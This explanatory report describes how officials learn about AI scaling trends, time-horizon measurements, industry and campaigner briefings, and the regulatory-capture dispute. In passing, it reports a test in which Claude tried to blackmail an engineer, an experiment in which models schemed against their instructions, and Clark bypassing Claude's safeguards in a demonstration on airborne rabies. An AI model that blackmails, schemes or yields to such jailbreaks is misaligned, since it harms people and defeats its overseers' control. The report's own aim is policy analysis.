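# How policymakers come to recognise and act on AI scaling and rapid capability progress

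## What scaling trends are and what a government response consists of

AI scaling is the practice of improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The improvement follows regular trends, and developers have published measurements of these trends since 2020. A company can use the measurements to estimate roughly how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. Most governments responded years later. How a minister or legislature comes to act on such a trend is largely a matter of public administration, but the process starts with understanding what the trend measures.

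### The scaling law

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a simple curve, a power law:

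L(C) = (C₀ / C)^a

L is the loss, and C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). C₀ is a constant, in the same units as C, equal to the compute at which the loss is 1. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at about 0.050 and C₀ at about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

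With those values, the formula gives the following losses. The last column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much compute. Increasing model size or data has much the same effect. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, puts the gain from doubling either at only a few percent.

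The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and a model of a suitable size for the budget. Within those limits, Kaplan and colleagues found that the model's internal shape hardly mattered. They saw no departure from the trend at the top of the range they tested, but noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. The exponent matters more than C₀, because C₀ depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

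Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the 2020 advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each in this case. The results differed partly because the 2020 experiments had used one training schedule for all models, whatever the length of the run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

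They tested the new recipe on a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the law in a fuller form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The loss cannot fall below E, however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would make some errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, rebuilt part of the underlying dataset and challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

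For officials, the useful part of this history is that corrections to the scaling law changed its numbers and practical advice a good deal, but not the direction of the trend. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ clearly in quality, as Chinchilla and Gopher did.

### Prediction error, benchmark scores and real work

Briefings often treat falling prediction error, rising benchmark scores and a growing ability to do real work as the same thing. Scaling laws describe only prediction error, also called loss. Loss changes smoothly, which makes it useful for planning a training run, but a minister can't use a figure such as a loss of 1.88. It may still become a policy measure. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the improvement over time in its models' perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss) and proposed it as a measure for pacing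 AI development.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score. Lower loss tends to bring higher scores, though researchers have found it hard to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the size of a training run. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described a year in which the best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%. It attributed such gains largely to better techniques rather than larger runs, above all to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on problems with checkable answers. An official who watched only training compute would have missed much of that progress. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026,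 includes a combined capability index that has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained this way, known as "reasoning" models, appeared in September 2024. Models without that training gained 6 points a year.

Evidence about real work is newer, and most of it comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

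The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate practical ability. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and of about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Some of that gap arises because an expert inside a company may finish a task up to ten times faster than the outside programmers who set the benchmark times. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's case is therefore strong on AI's present ability but weaker on how that ability is changing, because OpenAI's own success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

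### Training compute, time horizon and doubling time

Training compute is the easiest of the common measures to estimate from outside a company. For language models, it is roughly six operations per parameter per training token. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times as much. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which gives officials another reason to understand the unit.

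Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the interval gives doubling times of 4.6 to 6 months. Using the 2020 exponent that relates loss to compute, a year of such growth would lower the loss by about 8%.

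The time horizon measures a model's ability in units that a non-specialist can picture. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's founders set up the organisation in 2023 so that the public and policymakers could follow the pace of progress. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

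METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. In May, METR added a notice to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and growth on some capabilities remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).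 Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for that long, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does it show that a model can replace someone for a day and a half, because the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, a computer can score them, and the human times are those of capable newcomers without background knowledge of the project. The 50% is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart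 has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about the tasks. The objection limits what one can infer about jobs, but it does not explain why horizons on these tasks have risen.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With a larger task set, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year, so a briefing that gives a doubling time without one is incomplete. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that set had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the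 calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could also change the doubling time.

Equal doublings of the time horizon on METR's chart may also represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

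### Who decides, and what counts as a response

Policymakers have very different powers. Ministers, and in the United States the president and cabinet secretaries, set priorities, direct departments within existing law, move money within approved limits and propose legislation. Their advisers have no formal power to make these decisions, but they influence what reaches the minister, which matters a lot when the subject is technical. A researcher who wants a new legal duty and persuades only an adviser can therefore gain at most a hearing. Civil servants draft policy options, commission tests, hire staff and write detailed rules under powers granted by a legislature. Legislators pass statutes, approve budgets and question witnesses, while their staff prepare the questions and much of the text. Security agencies assess threats, can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge, and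 warn ministers, but they rarely have authority over companies outside their own field.

A response usually passes through several steps. A developer or researcher presents a trend to officials, and someone checks whether it is real. Officials then take the matter up or put it off, often without anyone choosing to delay. If they take it up, a person with authority makes a decision. The government gives the work an owner, a named person or team with the duty, authority and means to deal with it, and legislators or regulators turn the decision into rules. Governments skip steps and go back to earlier ones, and some create a team first and have it check the trend.

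Each step takes time, and the trend continues meanwhile. If a measure takes effect two years after the decision, the compute behind a frontier model would rise 25-fold in that time at the growth rates above, and the time horizon nearly 50-fold, if both trends continue, which is uncertain. Even reporting has struggled to keep up. Bengio and colleagues issued an interim update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, nine months after the first edition because a yearly report was too slow.

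A government recognises a trend when an official or public body acknowledges that it exists and matters, for example in a speech, a hearing, a strategy paper or a signed joint declaration. It acts when it changes what someone must do, may spend or works on, for example through a legal duty, a budget or a staffed team. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask what would remain if the official who made the announcement left office the next day. A promised bill would still be only a promise, so it counts as recognition. A statute that takes effect in a year would still impose a duty from a set date, so it counts as action, though late action. A new unit with no staff is recognition, and so is a voluntary agreement with companies unless it comes with money, staff or legal consequences.

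A government that recognises a trend, finds the evidence thin and pays for better measurement may do more good than one that quickly bases a rule on the wrong number. Governments sometimes act without recognising a trend, for example when a ministry buys computing power for industrial reasons and later finds this useful for testing models.

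## How developers and researchers present capability trends to officials

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy team, wrote in a 2023 online comment that the team taught policymakers about scaling trends and their relevance to safety without waiting to be asked. He said the team also promoted a few specific proposals and answered requests from governments, which had risen sharply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

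The proposals mostly built on work already under way. Clark thought tests of AI safety were poor, so the team put time into the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST could standardise better tests and spread them through government. The team also supported the National AI Research Resource, a plan for public computing power, so that more researchers could study large models. A third proposal was red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Clark called this "shovel ready" because officials could promote it for existing models and it would probably help with larger ones too.

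The team tried to meet every request for help from officials, regardless of their rank. Clark gave two reasons: Anthropic was well placed to provide good information, and he expected policymakers to give more weight later to companies that had turned up before it was in their interest. The second reason is openly strategic, and critics accuse AI companies of briefing officials out of self-interest. Clark said the team also raised points that did not favour Anthropic, such as the serious safety problems of large models. He told Axios (2024) that the company wanted to be "quite honest brokers". His account is good evidence of what the team tried to do but weak evidence of its effect, because it includes no count of meetings and no example of an official who changed course.

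### The argument behind the briefings

Clark said the briefings largely followed a paper he had written with Deep Ganguli, a colleague who studied the effects of AI on society. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model's overall performance is predictable, while its specific abilities, uses and outputs are not. Companies can estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, which attracts investment and gives them strong reasons to build and sell it. But they may release it without knowing much of what it can do, and they can't foresee its effects.

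The two halves of the argument are compatible for the same reason that a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Any single task makes up a tiny part of all the text that a model learns to predict. Ability at that task can jump while the average over everything improves smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues took three examples from earlier research:

| Task and model family | Smaller models | Larger models |
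|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, a test of language understanding (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs to solve set problems (Google models) | 6% of programs correct at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. For a three-digit answer, if errors in each digit are independent, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits, a much steadier climb. A researcher who tracked single digits could have predicted the ability. The jump is still real for users, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to them.

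Other abilities stay hidden because nobody has thought to look for them. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this with a task they believe no language model should perform: predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared their models with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had not been trained for this task but was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased, wrongly predicting reoffending 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times as often when the prompt included it. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, and its false alarms were more frequent than the model's for both groups.

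Users can also find abilities that the developer meant to block. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players soon found inputs that made it discuss any subject. Some harms grow smoothly instead of jumping. In Anthropic's tests, larger models produced steadily more toxic text, even though their overall predictions were better.

Ganguli and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate a thesis, so the examples can't show how common sudden jumps in capability are. They thought jumps happen in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, and they asked for a systematic study. Their argument holds as long as jumps are common enough that nobody can rule one out. If that is right, an official who waits for a forecast of a specific danger may be waiting for something no developer can supply. It makes more sense to fund broad testing for new abilities,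 which the paper recommended along with red teaming, audits and public computing power. Public research on leading models would have been cheap by the standards of big science, since training one then cost between one and ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost five billion to build.

### Graphs, demonstrations, testimony, notes and essays

A trend graph is the best way to show officials how fast AI capabilities are changing, but the impression it gives depends heavily on the vertical axis. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months for three years, which makes it 512 times larger. On an ordinary axis, the line has climbed only about 4% of the chart's height by the halfway point, so growth looks negligible at first and then sudden. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, the same data form a straight line and the last doubling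 looks no bigger than the first. Researchers like this version because it makes a departure from the trend easy to spot, but a minister unfamiliar with logarithmic axes may mistake the straight line for slow, steady growth. Writing the actual values next to a few of the points helps with either axis.

Clark also tried to convey the rate of change without a technical graph. In September 2025 Anthropic planned to double its Washington staff and open an office there the following year, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*. Clark and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, were about to visit congressional leaders and committee heads. Clark said that exponential change, which people do tend to misjudge, was "the hardest concept to communicate". He planned to tell members that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue of $5 billion was "small potatoes" compared with where it would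 be in a year, and that AI would affect their constituents in many more ways. Legislators can readily understand revenue and effects on constituents. However, revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is a loose guide to what models can do, and citing it also promotes the company.

A live demonstration makes an ability or a weakness hard to dismiss. When Clark spoke to the Congressional AI Caucus, he showed members Claude and then broke its safeguards in front of them. He recalled getting the model to play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne. He said he breaks the system whenever he demonstrates it, so that his audience sees the safety problem along with the product. Briefers have kept using the method. In April 2026, members of a House committee received a briefing on AI models with their safeguards bypassed, a week before OpenAI and Anthropic met the committee about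 their advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

Demonstrations are limited because the presenter chooses the case. One success does not show how often the model succeeds, and a model that answers a question about rabies has not necessarily given instructions that would work. A single demonstration also cannot show a trend, though giving the same task to two models released a year apart would. Officials test models informally whenever they use a chatbot, often with poor results. One UK parliamentary staffer told a campaigner that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones.

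Formal testimony puts claims about AI progress on the public record and lets legislators question them. Jack Clark testified on 25 June 2025 before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. He defined powerful AI as a major advance on existing systems and compared it to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre. The questioning continued in writing after the hearing. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), dated 10 September, Clark answered Representative Seth Moulton, who had asked which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable.

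Witnesses have to fit their testimony to the committee's chosen subject, which at this hearing was competition with China. On the morning of the hearing, Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) previewed Clark's message, including his remark that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do. Members could cite his point about China to argue for faster AI development, or his point about other work to argue for safety rules. Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who considered the hearing Congress's most serious discussion yet of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Wildeford picked out a clip from *The Matrix* played by the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, and a question from the Republican Neal Dunn about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.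 Both suggest that members were paying attention, but they don't have much to do with how fast models improve, a topic that is easily lost in a hearing.

Staff can keep a short written note, copy it and pass it to someone who was not in the room. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, prepared for meetings with congressional offices in April 2026, consists of a four-page briefing to leave behind and a one-page reference card for the presenter. The briefing covers who is worried, how fast AI is improving, which troubling behaviours researchers have recorded and what Congress could do. The main danger of a short note is that writers tend to cut qualifications first, such as the success rate, the type of task and the starting year, because the sentence still reads well without them. A note should therefore keep those details with its most important number, even if that means leaving out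 a second number.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that if scaling continued for only another year or two, AI would probably reach the "country of geniuses" that Clark had described to Congress. Anthropic had been vaguer two and a half years earlier. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of the company and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, told a Senate forum in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions could begin "perhaps in the coming decade".

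Amodei said the earlier briefings had persuaded so few people because AI resembled an ordinary consumer technology to anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time. He added that the developers themselves did not know what form the effects would take, which made good rules hard to design even for a government that wanted them. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had described the same gap between predictable progress and unpredictable abilities. Anthropic had therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs.

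By June 2026 he thought the evidence justified stronger regulation. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that leading models posed a serious risk to cybersecurity. Anthropic now wanted independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. The government would be able to block a model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

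In an essay, an author can move from a measurement to a prediction without being interrupted. The published scaling laws cover only models' prediction error, but Amodei wrote that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Benchmark scores and time horizons are a reasonable basis for expecting more progress, but they are separate evidence from the scaling laws. Officials reading such an essay should ask which measurement supports each step.

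### Advocates from outside the companies

Many officials first hear about AI risk from campaigners. The best-documented effort is by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff alone.

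ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament at the start. García Martínez first looked for members who already had an interest in AI, then found that cold emails reached more people with little effort. She followed up persistently, offered a 45-minute briefing and asked at the end of each meeting for an introduction to a colleague. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A typical MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, so most offices had nobody with time to study AI.

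She made little use of capability trends in her pitch. She opened with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and showed the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. They had more credibility with lawmakers than she did as a stranger. She followed with opinion polls, press articles, comparisons with the safety rules for bridges, medicines and aircraft, and an experiment in which AI models had schemed against their instructions. About a third of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. Relying on expert names is quick and easy to repeat, but it doesn't give lawmakers the measurement they need to tell later whether the danger has grown or receded.

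In a newer account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports a larger number of meetings, over 150 between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and lawmakers themselves attended 126 of those. There were about eight first briefings a month, usually with two ControlAI staff present. Roughly 59 of the first briefings were with MPs or their offices, equal to about 9% of the 650 seats in the Commons. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign statement, which also called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

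The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruiting became easier. Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on had wrongly warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez also recalls a parliamentarian interrupting her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about it. After that, she raised practical next steps much earlier.

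ControlAI has since expanded abroad. On its US page, it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but it does not give separate figures for the two groups. In its 2025 impact report, its head, Andrea Miotti, says it has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in total and that the work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

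All of these figures come from the organisation that did the briefings. The counts of meetings and supporters are probably accurate, because a campaign has records of its meetings and public supporters can be checked by name. The claim that the briefings caused the change is weaker, because there is no comparison group. García Martínez herself names visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, and the speed of AI development as other causes. Dividing 100 supporters by 126 lawmakers would give a misleading success rate for the briefings, because support also spread between colleagues and through emails from constituents. A lawmaker who signs a statement has recognised the problem but has not necessarily acted on it.

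*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written dialogue by Akash and hath, gives an earlier and more modest account from Washington. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff while working at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement that ControlAI later used. Wasil had little policy experience. He sent a short mass email to staff who worked on technology and was surprised by how many replied. Most of the staff he met were junior or mid-level. He usually introduced himself, outlined his concerns about global security and his ideas for regulation, and then paused for questions.

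Wasil found staff more open than he had expected. Many wanted basic explanations, such as what a large language model is, and were grateful to find someone who would answer. Roughly 10% of offices were thinking about introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Others were worried about extinction but did not plan to work on it and were glad that someone else was. Wasil counted about four people who cared a lot and were in a position to help move a bill forward, or 6% to 8% of his meetings if he met each person once. He thought finding them was probably the most useful result of the trip.

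Wasil would have prepared differently a second time. Staff kept asking whether he had draft legislation, and he did not. His written proposal was too long, at more than 20 pages, and he started carrying a one-page summary only halfway through. He had also placed loss of control over AI in a longer list of dangers and later wished he had emphasised it more. ControlAI put extinction in its first sentence and still found supporters, so his caution may have been unnecessary, although the two campaigns took place in different countries more than a year apart.

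His account is also self-reported, and people who answer an unsolicited email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Both Wasil and García Martínez warn that staff and politicians are polite to almost everyone. They looked instead for actions that take effort or carry some risk, such as an introduction, a draft sent for comment or a public commitment, and any briefer could do the same.

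Universities offer longer briefings. In August 2023, 28 congressional staffers attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). They worked for individual members and for committees on commerce, foreign affairs and strategic trade with China. Three days gives staffers time to learn how to interpret a measurement, which a 45-minute pitch does not. But a workshop of this size reaches few of the thousands of staff Congress employs.

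### A proposal for governments to measure progress themselves

Officials who rely on visiting developers and researchers for figures learn about the trends those visitors choose to present. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments produce the figures themselves. Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic. They pointed out that governments already relied on regular statistics for inflation and road traffic, but for AI they convened expert groups as needed, which was slow and haphazard.

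Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system recognises faces. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. NIST had shown in 2019 that a public body could do the measurement. It tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect such data continuously instead of through occasional audits.

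The proposal covered AI systems already in use as well as new research. Governments would test commercial products for bias and reliability, follow scores on established benchmarks, count publications and estimate how much computing power different projects used. Because computing power and ability rise together in language models, officials could use these estimates to identify early which companies were likely to produce the most capable systems. Governments would set the questions and keep the core data, and could pay universities or companies for some of the work.

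Whittlestone and Clark thought the plan would most likely fail if a government created a measurement body with no link to decision-makers. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a named policy team with a problem to solve. A labour ministry, for instance, could track how widely companies use AI for particular tasks, and a security department could run competitions to find weaknesses in common vision systems.

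They also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would release harmful products that officials had no tools to deal with. Governments would be caught by surprise and pass hurried, poorly informed laws. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial needs. The last prediction looks partly right, since by late 2026 much of the evidence on AI's performance in real work came from AI companies. However, METR, which produced the best-known trend, is a nonprofit.

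Whittlestone and Clark's plan assumed that governments would study products as an ordinary customer could buy them and would not seek access to a company's internal information. This part of the plan has aged badly, because officials would not learn of a model until it went on sale. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for much more, including mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. The aim is to help governments know when to restrain AI development. The reports would also help officials learn of a dangerous model before its release. The paper also concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so even a government with full access would have trouble knowing what to measure.

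### From three numbers to a minister's briefing

In June 2026 METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust. At eight hours a day, they come to about one and a half days, nine days and nearly seven weeks of work.

The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The two larger values are also far above 16 hours, and METR had said a month earlier that its measurements were unreliable beyond that point. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours in February, so an adviser who reported only the lowest value would show no progress in four months, while one who reported only the highest would show more than four doublings.

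An alarmist note to a minister might read:

> AI can now do seven weeks of a professional's work without supervision. By next spring it will do six months' worth.

The writer has picked the largest value and left out that it describes a 50% success rate. The writer also calls tasks drawn mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity "a professional's work", and presents the time a person would need for them as time that the AI works alone. The forecast then adds two more doublings to a number that METR did not trust. If the minister repeats the claim and a later measurement is much lower, the next warning will be harder to believe.

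An empty note might read:

> Estimates of AI capability vary widely and experts disagree about their significance. Officials will continue to monitor the situation.

Nothing in the briefing is false, but the minister would not learn from it that the measured trend has been rising fast for years, and would have no decision to make.

A better version would be:

> By the lowest of three estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes about half of the test tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person a day and a half. The other two estimates put that task length at nine working days and almost seven weeks. METR, the independent group that produced the estimates, considers none of them robust, and its tests are unreliable for tasks longer than two working days. The length of task that leading models can complete on these tests has doubled about every four months since 2023. The results are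 weak evidence about work that needs judgment. We ask the department to decide by Friday whether to fund tests of this model on the two cyber tasks that most concern it.

This note leads with the lowest figure because it is the only one within the range that METR's tests can measure. It includes the other two to show how uncertain the estimate is. It does not offer 71 hours as a compromise, because being in the middle does not make a value more likely to be right. The note states the trend's starting year, and the trend is based on many models, so it does not depend on this model's result. The final sentence gives the minister a decision that is useful whichever estimate is closest, and the tests would produce evidence about the department's own problem. METR published results on longer tasks in November, and a note written after that should start from them.

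## How officials can check what developers tell them

Officials get much of their evidence on AI progress from the companies that build the models, and those companies have a stake in how officials respond. A developer can attract investors and may also win favourable rules by reporting rapid progress, or it may avoid rules altogether by playing that progress down. But officials can't ignore everyone with an interest, because few other people know how the models work.

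### The regulatory capture dispute

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in AI followed a speech by Jack Clark at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called modern AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he had become less sceptical after a decade of watching new abilities emerge from more computing power, and that he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun writing some of the code for their successors. His policy request was comparatively mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned behaviour. He added that a public crisis makes it easier for policymakers to justify more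 ambitious measures, which a suspicious listener could take as a strategy.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. In his version of capture, a company frightens the government into passing strict rules that only it can easily meet, and the rules then drive out start-ups and open-source models.

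Clark found the charge "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and asked whether Sacks had ever published a plan for the federal regulation he claimed to want, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025). Anthropic had recently backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The White House had supported a failed attempt to impose a ten-year ban on states passing AI laws.

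A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a more specific answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. Amodei added that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that he would have preferred one federal standard.

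Most of the people who joined the dispute had interests of their own. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, was a partner in a firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, ran xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

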